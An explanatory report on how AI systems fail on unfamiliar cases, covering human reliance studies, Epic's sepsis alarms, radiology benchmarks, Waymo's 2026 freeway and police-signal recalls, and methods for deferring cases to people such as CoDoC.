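On familiar cases, participants with AI help did worse than the AI alone in every dataset, whichever kind of help they had. The gap was almost always smaller on unfamiliar cases. Participants still did clearly worse than the AI on the unfamiliar biographies. On the unfamiliar defendants, they did slightly better than the AI with a few kinds of help, but the difference was never statistically significant.

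The gap narrowed for different reasons in the two tasks. With young defendants, participants followed fewer of the AI's wrong predictions, most clearly in the ICPSR data. With short biographies, they accepted more of its correct predictions, perhaps because they had too little text to feel sure of their own answers.

In the pilot study for ICPSR, some participants rejected the AI's predictions because its reasoning looked wrong. The AI associated violent offences with keeping the terms of release, and one participant expected the opposite. Liu and colleagues suggest that people accused of serious crimes may behave more carefully because they have more to lose. Intuition can therefore be a poor guide to whether a pattern is wrong.

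Interactive explanations did not improve accuracy, although participants found them more useful than fixed ones in the two tasks about defendants. Participants who used them were more likely to say that a defendant's age (in ICPSR) or race and sex (in COMPAS) had influenced their predictions.

Liu and colleagues chose the cut-offs and random samples that made the AI's accuracy fall most, so a typical shift may lower it less. Their participants were not judges, and the AI was far simpler than the models hospitals now use. The experiment shows that people's accuracy can fall on the same cases as the AI's, but it can't show how a radiologist would compare with modern software.

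### Do people notice when the AI gets worse?

A person who is better than the AI on unfamiliar cases still has to realise when to stop relying on it. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin tested how people rely on a model after its inputs have changed. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) reports that they found people relied on the AI *more* on unfamiliar cases, where it was less accurate. Liu and colleagues found the opposite with young defendants, but a similar result with short biographies. Perhaps unfamiliar cases also make people doubt themselves, so the AI's answer looks better by comparison.

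A mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases seems particularly difficult. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, participants adjusted an AI's numerical predictions. Those who saw both kinds of case treated them too similarly, when the unfamiliar ones needed larger adjustments. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind.

A warning on each unfamiliar case reduced the error by an average of 35%, a label on each familiar case reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. People in this experiment could correct the AI much better when they knew which cases needed it, but this labeling only works if the software can detect unfamiliar cases.

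Lai and colleagues asked people to decide in advance when to trust the AI. They had 240 online workers choose keywords for a program that detects abusive comments, and the program could act only on comments containing one of those keywords. When the program's training data came from the same online community as the comments, the keywords and the program together did better than either alone. When the training data came from somewhere else, the keywords made the program's flags more reliable, but the combination did worse than the keywords alone because the AI contributed too little on unfamiliar comments.

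### A sepsis alarm in new hospitals

Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a program for predicting sepsis in 2018 that hundreds of American hospitals installed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the program's AUC in independent tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Wong and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the program's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so an alarm based on the order may come too late to help.

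Epic released a second version of its sepsis program in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using the records of its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the alarm threshold at each one so that the program caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
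|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to trigger an alarm | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version performed about as well at four new health systems as it had in Epic's own tests. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and only Michigan fell below that range, by 0.01. The first version's AUC at the same four systems ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

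The results still varied a lot between sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, because only 60% of them reached even 14. MetroHealth had the highest specificity, but only one in five of its alarms was correct because sepsis was so rare there. With Oregon's sepsis rate and the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would have been correct. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that the sepsis rate and the case definition both strongly affect how well a model appears to perform.

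Doctors were still needed for some patients because the program had no usable score for them. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who already had sepsis by then, who made up 9.8% to 30.1% of cases, depending on the site.

The program's correct predictions of sepsis typically came before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when sepsis is suspected). The median lead ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours in Michigan. But this does not show that the program recognises sepsis better than doctors do. The study counted a case as sepsis only if it involved a culture and antibiotics, so it left out any case the doctors never suspected, even if the program had raised an alarm. The study also can't show how many false alarms doctors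 would have raised if they had tried to predict sepsis as early as the program did.

### Specialists on difficult radiology cases

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compared radiologists, trainees and five general-purpose AI models on the same 50 expert-level cases, which covered several types of scan.

| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
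| GPT-5, the best of the AI models | 30% |

This is the clearest human advantage in any of these tests, but it comes from a small set of cases chosen for their difficulty. The models were general chatbots from 2025, used through their ordinary websites, so their scores are a poor guide to newer models or to software built for one kind of scan. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which images the models were trained on, so the cases may have been hard for them without being unlike their training data.

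GPT-4 outscored doctors in the diagnosis trial described earlier, but a person had already described in words everything visible in those cases. In RadLE, the models had to find the abnormality themselves.

Specialists have a kind of training distribution too. The trainees already knew a good deal of radiology, yet they got fewer than half of the cases right. An experienced radiologist has presumably seen or read about many more of these conditions. That makes the radiologist a useful backup when the AI meets a disease that is new to it, but the radiologist may not do well on a disease that is new to both. In the study of very rare diseases mentioned in the previous section, doctors were right only about half the time even with an AI's help.

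RadLE included only difficult cases, so it can't show how far the radiologists' accuracy fell from its level on ordinary scans. To measure that, researchers would have to test the same specialists and the same AI on both familiar and unfamiliar cases, as Liu and colleagues did with online workers.

### Do broader training and larger models solve the problem?

One objection is that unfamiliar cases are a temporary problem. If developers train a large enough model on data from enough hospitals, few patients will be unlike any in the data.

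Several results support this view. GPT-5 did much better than Llama 4 on Chanda and colleagues' questions about case reports newer than the models' training data. Older, specialised programs sometimes transferred well too. Zech and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which a program's AUC at outside hospitals ranged from 0.889 to 0.983. Epic's second sepsis program was much better than its first, but the improvement came from a new type of model and local adjustment, so it isn't evidence that training on data from more hospitals helps.

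Training on data from more hospitals can also introduce new shortcuts. Zech and colleagues got their highest score on familiar X-rays by adding a second hospital, but the gain did not carry over to X-rays from Indiana. Because the researchers knew about the shortcut, they could remove it by balancing the pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. In a dataset from hundreds of hospitals, developers would have to find many such differences, and some may not be recorded anywhere.

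Broader training probably helps most with covariate shift. A program trained on images from 50 types of scanner is less likely to fail on the 51st than a program trained on images from only one. Broader training helps less with label shift, because data from a million patients elsewhere doesn't show how common a disease is at a particular hospital. The hospital has to supply that information or adjust the alarm threshold, as Google's researchers had to when their mammography system flagged too many women in London.

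Concept shift is the hardest kind of shift to solve with more data. If two hospitals define sepsis differently, the same patient can have sepsis at one and not at the other. A model that receives only the patient's measurements must give both hospitals the same answer, so it will be wrong at one of them however much data it was trained on. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the second Epic program was trained on one particular definition. A hospital that adopts a different definition can tell its doctors about the change, but it would have to retrain the program on newly labelled records. A language model might need only the new definition in its instructions, though none of these studies tested that.

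## Which road situations still defeat driverless cars?

Most of the public evidence on how driverless cars handle unusual situations comes from Waymo. In 2026 the company recalled its cars over how they handled flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, while also reporting far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. Both can be true because a crash average depends mainly on ordinary traffic, so it is weak evidence of how cars handle rare situations.

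### Waymo's crash record

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Analysts make such comparisons using the number of crashes per mile driven. A 95% reduction would mean one serious crash over the distance in which human drivers have 20.

Comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers is fair only if both rates cover the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road. Driverless-car companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, whereas human drivers may not report minor ones. Counting only serious crashes avoids much of that problem. Matching the roads is harder, because Waymo began running driverless taxis on California's freeways only in November 2025, and most of its miles probably come from slower streets. A crash rate for the whole fleet therefore can't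 show how safe the cars are on freeways.

The cars' advantage also depends on which human drivers they are compared with. Waymo attributes its advantage to fewer crashes from impairment, distraction and error. An average that includes drunk and distracted drivers is the right benchmark for a taxi that replaces typical car trips, but a sober professional driver would be harder to beat.

The 95% is Waymo's own figure, and the independent evidence is more limited. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, based on the newspaper's analysis of federal data. Its crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road. The rate can fall while crashes rise if mileage grows faster. For example, a fleet that drives four times as far and has three times as many crashes has a crash rate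 a quarter lower. But this analysis compares Waymo with its own past, so it doesn't test the claim about human drivers.

All driverless-car companies together have reported 218 crashes with injuries and two deaths to NHTSA since 2021, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly. Of the 218, 183 involved minor injuries and seven serious ones. These totals don't include mileage or who was at fault, so they can't be used to compare driverless cars with human drivers.

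The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is still investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The agency reports that the child had minor injuries. Even a very good average safety record across the fleet would not show whether an attentive driver could have avoided that collision.

### Closed lanes in the spring

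Waymo described the first freeway failures in a recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone. The same thing happened five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into an active construction area. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said his car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge. According to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, cars in the spring incidents passed flashing lights, signs and cones.

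Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. SFist (2026) reports that the pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. In June, Waymo recalled all 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a driver. The first version of the filing, sent to NHTSA on 17 June, only outlined the remedy. Waymo owns all the cars and updates their software itself, so none had to go to a garage. Every car had the new software by 29 June.

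Human drivers normally treat a row of cones as a barrier, even if a car could fit through the gaps, because the cones are there to keep traffic away from the people working behind them. According to Waymo's filing, its cars went through because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

A simplified calculation shows how these two faults differ. Suppose the software estimates the probability, p, that a lane is closed. It assigns a penalty C to driving in a closed lane and a penalty H to staying near some other hazard, such as a lorry drifting towards the car. It moves into the lane if

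p · C < H

With invented penalties of 30 for not entering a lane (H) and 100 for entering a closed one (C), the car enters whenever its estimated probability that the lane is closed (p) is below 0.3. If the lane is in fact closed, the car has failed to recognize the closure. If C is 25 instead, the car enters even when p = 1, so it drives into a lane it has correctly identified as closed. Training on more images of cones could raise p in the first case but would not help in the second, where somebody has to change the penalty.

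Waymo's update addressed both faults. It made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed how the cars handle planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that enter a construction zone.

### The failures return in the autumn

Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to the filing, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July. In August the company expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego.

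Waymo's cars then started entering closed lanes again. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a November recall filing, number 26E086, that lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes that were coned off for construction. These were probably the three cars that California officials reported in a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame.

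Another Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break on 6 November. In a traffic break, a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that California Highway Patrol officers were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 so that debris could be cleared. Rivers reports that the Waymo car briefly used the shoulder. Several officers blocked it with their vehicles, and it then stayed back with the other traffic.

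In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes meeting his first traffic break after moving to California. He didn't know what it was, but when he saw a police car swerving in front of him with its lights on, he could guess what the officer wanted, so he slowed down and stayed behind it. When Police1 reported the incident, Waymo had not yet explained its car's behaviour. The software may not have recognised the weaving as an instruction, or it may have treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake.

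On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. According to Engadget, the ban will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Waymo said the following week that it had stopped freeway driving in all its other US markets.

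On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic. Rivers reports that each appears to cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars. The company calls the recalls "standard steps" in testing and refining its technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. On 30 November, Waymo was still working on the software for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

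Waymo says that none of the 11 autumn incidents in closed lanes caused a collision or an injury. That is reassuring, but 11 is a small sample. Even if one such incident in five ended in a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing no collisions in 11 incidents (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09). Road workers are most at risk and unusually exposed, since they rely on the closure to keep traffic away from them.

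### A police officer out of sight

The other November recall, number 26E087, concerns a crash on 8 May. The most detailed account comes from the car-news site AutoSpies. Officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and the Waymo car stopped when one of them signalled to it. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms that the car followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer.

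Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report from Waymo that probably describes the same crash, although the copy omits the exact day in May. It places the collision in Austin, Texas, at 10:01 a.m. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph, and the other car had entered the intersection because an officer directed it to. Both cars needed towing, but Waymo reported no injuries. Waymo wrote that its car stopped and then proceeded once cross traffic had cleared. It did not mention an officer telling the car to stop, so a reader could take the crash for an ordinary misjudgement at a junction.

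A human driver would normally assume that an order to stop stands until an officer changes it. If a bus passes between them, the driver waits for it to move and looks for the officer again. The Waymo car's software apparently failed to retain the instruction once the officer was hidden. Recognition was probably not the main problem, because the car had responded correctly while the officer was visible. Waymo had described a similar fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which cars stopped for school buses and set off again while the lights were still flashing.

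AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out the software update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and Reuters reports that it finished on 6 November. The delay may partly reflect how hard the problem is. The software also needs a way to tell when an officer's instruction has expired, because a car that keeps waiting after the officer has left would block the intersection.

### Water that the car had detected

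On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit, which Engadget places in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow down for such water on faster roads but not stop.

The car had enough warning to avoid the flood but only slowed down. A careful driver would have stopped or turned round, because the surface of the water doesn't show how deep it is, though some people do drive into floods. On a fast road with a few inches of water, driving through slowly may be safer than stopping. The software could therefore have wrongly applied a reasonable response for most wet roads to a deep flood.

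Waymo first narrowed its cars' operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. But about two weeks after the recall, SFist reported that Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

### How unfamiliar were these situations?

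Situations missing from the training data may explain some of these failures, but Waymo's filings and the details of the incidents point to other causes as well. Only Waymo can check what its data contain.

| Situation | What a careful driver would infer | What probably went wrong | Was it out-of-distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lane | Cones mean keep out, even where a car fits between them | Recognition, priorities or both | Unlikely for closures in general, possible for some layouts |
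| Police traffic break | The officer wants everyone to stay behind | The software didn't treat the weaving as an instruction | Plausible |
| Officer hidden from view | The order to stop still applies | The software didn't preserve the instruction | Unlikely for hand signals, possible for the blocked view |
| Flooded road | The water may be too deep, so stop | The car detected the water but only slowed down | Probably not the main cause |

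Construction zones are common, and Waymo had at least 13 failures to learn from before it wrote the June update. Waymo's explanation includes wrong priorities, which can cause a failure even if the training data contain thousands of similar closures. A particular arrangement of cones, merging lanes and fast traffic might also have been new to the software.

According to the crash report, the police-directed intersection was inside the operational design domain, so Waymo expected its cars to manage there without a driver. That does not establish whether the training data included an officer disappearing behind traffic.

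The traffic break is the best candidate for an unfamiliar case. It is rare enough that Hogan had to work out what it meant when he first saw one, but developers can simulate it as often as they like. If Waymo had already done so, a planning fault would again be the more likely explanation. Without the company's account, it is impossible to tell whether the cause was unfamiliarity or a planning fault.

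These distinctions affect how a person could help. A person might recognise something the software does not. If the software detects a flood but ranks the danger too low, changing that ranking could solve the problem without a person in each car. A highway agency's planned closures may need even less intervention, since the company can reroute its cars beforehand.

### Can a person improvise where an update can't?

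The argument for keeping a person available is that developers can write updates only for failures they have seen or imagined, and others will keep happening. Hogan's examples include someone who isn't a police officer waving a car through a red light, and a police diversion that leads onto a freeway where the car isn't allowed to drive. A person facing such a situation for the first time can consider what the other people are trying to do and act on that. In Hogan's view, driving depends on this social understanding as well as on traffic rules.

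The autumn incidents support the sceptics of software updates, though for a slightly different reason. Closed lanes were already a known problem. Waymo had investigated them, changed the software and updated every affected car, but its cars still drove past cones. Three more incidents occurred on 9 November, despite an update on 6 November. An update may therefore fail to fix even a known fault, at least when the fault can appear in many layouts.

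The totals of 13 incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn don't show whether the June update made the cars safer. Waymo had more cars by November and had expanded its service area, so incidents could have increased even if each car had become less likely to enter a closed lane. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many closures the cars met before and after the update, and how many they entered.

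Software updates can spread a lesson much faster than human drivers can. Waymo could install its June software on the whole fleet within two weeks of finishing it, whereas a driver who learns from a near miss can't pass the lesson on to thousands of others that quickly. But the whole fleet can also share a fault. On one day in May, seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes. If seven different people had been driving, one might have followed another through a gap by mistake, but the rest would have had a chance to notice.

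People intervened in these failures mostly from offices. In May, Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars had entered closed lanes. In the autumn, cars continued to use freeways through at least eight incidents, and the statewide ban came only after another three. Managers and regulators can stop a whole fleet without reacting within seconds, provided they act on the incident reports. During the traffic break, however, officers on the road had to improvise with their own vehicles. The Highway Patrol had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident when Police1 published its report.

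Human drivers also enter closed lanes and floodwater, and the incident counts don't include a human rate for comparison, so this evidence doesn't establish that humans would have done better overall. Hogan's account shows that a person can interpret an unfamiliar traffic break correctly, but not how many drivers misinterpret one.

The strongest objection to putting people back in charge is the crashes they would cause on ordinary roads. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over the distance that Waymo's fleet covers. If the 95% figure is correct, Waymo's cars would have five. Switching to human drivers to avoid the unusual failures would add 95 serious crashes, far more than the closed-lane incidents have caused so far. People's better improvisation would justify those extra crashes only if the unusual failures were much more dangerous than they have been, or if the 95% figure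 were badly wrong.

The calculation doesn't apply directly to the freeway ban because it uses a fleet-wide average. Engadget notes that without freeways, Waymo's trips may become longer and more expensive compared with Uber or Lyft. Some passengers may then choose a human driver, while others will spend more time on surface streets in a Waymo. Whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes depends on how safely Waymo's cars drive on freeways compared with human drivers, including where crews are working. Waymo says it may test freeway driving outside California with human safety drivers in the cars.

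## How can a system tell that it should hand a case to a person?

An AI that beats doctors on average can still be worse than a doctor on a particular case, and a good system would hand over exactly those cases. For each case, it should defer if

P(person right) − c > P(AI right)

where P is the probability of being right about this case and c is the cost of asking, in the same units as accuracy. If a hospital thinks a radiologist's reading is worth paying for only when it adds at least one correct diagnosis per 50 readings, c is 0.02. When the AI has a 90% chance of being right about a scan, the hospital should then ask a radiologist only if the radiologist's chance is above 92%. If some errors do more harm than others, the rule compares expected harm instead of accuracy.

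Nobody knows either probability when a case arrives, so the system has to estimate both. It can use the AI's own confidence, a model trained on the past mistakes of both the AI and the person, or a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs.

### A confidence threshold

The simplest method is to hand over every case in which the AI's confidence is below some level, such as 90%. This requires only the confidence score that the AI already produces, but it doesn't account for whether a person would do better. For example, the system will refer a blurred scan to a radiologist even if the radiologist can't read it either.

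A more serious problem is that an AI can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar inputs. A typical image classifier gives each label k a score zₖ and turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities of the known labels always add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "none of these". If a program that knows only cats and dogs gives an image a score of 5 for cat and 1 for dog, its confidence in "cat" is 98%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an image of an aeroplane can also get a confident label like this when it shares the features that separate cats from dogs.

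In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise surgical instruments in videos of human gallbladder operations, then showed it videos of robotic kidney operations on pigs, where the instruments were different. When the program labelled something a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on the familiar videos and 94% on the unfamiliar ones. A rule that refers low-confidence images to a person would therefore tend to refer the wrong ones.

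Raising the threshold may not help much. In the experiment with abusive comments described earlier, Lai and colleagues applied a program trained on Wikipedia comments to comments from Reddit. Of the comments that the program rated at least 93% likely to be abusive, only 58% were abusive.

### Training on both sets of mistakes

In "learning to defer", developers train a model on the person's answers as well as the correct ones. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained a model together with its option to pass a case on, so that the training took account of the errors of whoever would receive it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "defer" as one more label beside the diagnoses. For each training example, the model tries to minimise

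−log p(correct label) − m · log p(defer)

where m is 1 if the person got that example right and 0 if not. With enough data, the model gives each diagnosis a share in proportion to its chance of being correct, and gives "defer" a share in proportion to the person's chance of being right.

Suppose 60% of patients with a certain kind of scan have the disease, 40% don't, and the person is right about 80% of such scans. As decimals, these three numbers add up to 1.8, so the model gives 0.33 to "disease" (0.6 ÷ 1.8), 0.22 to "no disease" and 0.44 to "defer". "Defer" gets the highest score, so the case goes to the person. This is the rule above with c set to zero.

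The method needs many cases for which developers know the AI's inputs, the person's answer and the correct answer. Like the diagnostic AI, it can also fail on cases unlike those in its training data. If the data include no X-rays of children, for example, they don't show whether the AI or a person reads such X-rays better.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate detector estimates how different a case is from the training data and sends the most unusual cases to a person. Many detectors use features, the numbers the AI uses to represent an image internally, and calculate how far an image's features are from those of the training images.

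Li and colleagues argue that this approach is fundamentally flawed because a classifier learns the features that separate its own labels, which may not include those that distinguish a new kind of object. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance-based detector could pick out dogs. The detector's AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, because the classifier's features for dogs were similar to those for cats.

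They also tested several proposed remedies:

- Adding an "anything else" label worked only for things resembling the examples of it. A program that knew keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.
- Training a program to be unsure about unusual images lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar ones. A hospital that did this might get a worse AI whenever it bought a new scanner.
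- Larger models with more training data were better at detection, but progress was slow. On a difficult test, even the largest model couldn't separate all the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones.

Part of this criticism matters less for deferral. Li and colleagues count it as an error when a detector flags a familiar but ambiguous image, but a hospital may well want a second opinion on such an image. It also has no reason to refer an image from a new scanner if the AI reads it well. The confident mistakes are a problem both for detecting unfamiliar images and for deciding when to defer.

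Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on microscope slides of tumours, surgical videos and brain scans. On images that were unfamiliar but closely related to the training data, the AI's confidence alone had an average AUC of 0.53. The best detector reached 0.96, but it had the advantage of being set up with examples of the unfamiliar images. It also seems to have relied on differences between scanners and laboratories. It did much worse when the slides came from the same scanner and institution and only the type of cell was new, which is worrying because a new disease can appear in images from a familiar scanner.

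### What an imperfect detector is worth

An invented example shows how good a detector has to be. Suppose 5% of cases are unfamiliar. The AI is right on 95% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, while the person is right on 88% of familiar cases and 80% of unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector would send the person every unfamiliar case and no familiar ones. A more realistic one catches 70% of the unfamiliar cases but also flags 10% of the familiar ones at random.

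The last column of the table assumes that an error on an unfamiliar case does ten times as much harm as an error on a familiar one.

| Who decides | Right answers | Harm per 10,000 cases, with unfamiliar errors counted ten times |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 93.25% | 2,475 |
| Person alone | 87.60% | 2,140 |
| Perfect detector | 94.25% | 1,475 |
| Realistic detector | 93.29% | 1,842 |

Perfect routing would raise accuracy by one percentage point over the AI alone, but the realistic detector loses almost all of that gain. In 10,000 cases, it sends the person 350 of the 500 unfamiliar ones, on which the person is 20 points more accurate than the AI, and this adds 70 right answers. It also sends 950 familiar cases, on which the person is 7 points less accurate, and this loses 66.5 right answers. The person therefore reads 1,300 cases for a net gain of 3.5 right answers.

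The reason is that most flagged cases are familiar. If u is the share of unfamiliar cases in a group, the person does better than the AI on that group when

20u > 7(1 − u)

or when u is above 7/27, about 26%. Over all cases u is only 5%, so the AI alone does far better than the person alone. Among the flagged cases u is 27% (350 of 1,300), which barely justifies asking the person.

If errors on unfamiliar cases are ten times as harmful, the 20 becomes 200 and the break-even share falls to about 3.4%. The person alone is then a better choice than the AI alone, despite making nearly twice as many errors. The realistic detector achieves 63% of the possible reduction in harm. Whether deferral is worthwhile can therefore depend more on how harmful the rare errors are than on average accuracy.

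Gutbrod and colleagues' results, applied to the same example, show roughly how well real detectors would perform. Each detector here flags 5% of familiar cases.

| Detector | Unfamiliar cases caught | Right answers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 24 | 88% | 93.80% |
| Second best | 51% | 93.43% |
| The AI's confidence alone | 8% | 93.00% |

Deferring on confidence alone would do slightly worse than never deferring. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the detector flags familiar cases at random. An AI is likely to be wrong more often on the familiar cases where it has low confidence, so handing those to a person would lose less than the estimate assumes.

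### CoDoC on mammograms and chest X-rays

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), developed by researchers at Google and elsewhere, learns at which levels of the AI's confidence clinicians have done better than the AI. For each past case, it needs the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or other follow-up (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). CoDoC doesn't use the image, and the hospital doesn't have to change its diagnostic AI.

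CoDoC compares how well the clinicians and the AI did at each score, on patients with and without the disease. Its users choose how to weigh sensitivity against specificity, and it defers to the clinicians at the scores where they did better by that weighting, typically those in the middle. A small dataset may contain so few cancers that many different cut-offs look equally good, so CoDoC smooths the data before comparing.

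*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of deferral on past mammograms of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First human reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
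| CoDoC with the first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with the first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, CoDoC did at least as well as double reading on both measures, while human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms, though the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

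CoDoC was also tested on chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where five commercial AI systems judged who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. All five did better than the radiologists. CoDoC still raised the specificity of three of them by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a significant loss of sensitivity, because the radiologists were right about some of the cases where the AI's output was uncertain.

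CoDoC could not improve the two best systems. Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether any rule based on confidence could have done so by letting CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and train on the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, it hardly beat the AI alone. A clinic could run the same check on its own records before paying radiologists to take referrals.

In another test, the mammography AI performed worse on American women from a population it had not been trained on. CoDoC, set to favor specificity, matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 50.0% and raised specificity from 88.0% to 91.2%, with a radiologist reading only about half of the cases. But the researchers had first tuned CoDoC on 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers, though they report that as few as 40 were enough for an improvement. This is good evidence that a hospital can adapt the routing to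 its own patients, but it doesn't show that CoDoC would detect an unexpected change. If the AI gives a new kind of cancer a score near zero, CoDoC will accept that result and not send the case to a radiologist.

All of these results come from historical records. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read a referred mammogram as they originally did, without an AI flagging it as uncertain. If they knew about the flag, they might look more carefully, or recall more women because they expect to find cancer.

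### When the patients or the expert change

Recent theory limits what any routing method can guarantee. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that no guarantee can hold under arbitrary distribution shift unless developers make assumptions about the shift or let the system decline some cases. If new patients can differ in any way from those in the training data, the same data can fit opposite diagnoses for a new patient, and a program that must always answer will sometimes be wrong.

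A system that can decline cases can avoid those errors, but it might have to decline nearly every case at a hospital with very different patients. Another approach in this literature accepts or rejects a new dataset as a whole. In practice, that would mean leaving the AI off at a new hospital until somebody has checked it there. Neither approach guarantees that the person who takes over will be right.

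Experiments on milder changes are more encouraging. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) adds deferral to an already trained model and reports good results across a range of datasets and data corruptions. However, it mainly concerns one model deferring to another, whose errors may be easier to predict than those of a tired radiologist.

The person's reliability can also change with fatigue and cognitive biases, but most earlier methods assume it is fixed, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. Their method uses a running record of the expert's recent right and wrong answers, so it can send fewer cases to someone whose accuracy has dropped. They tested it on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech.

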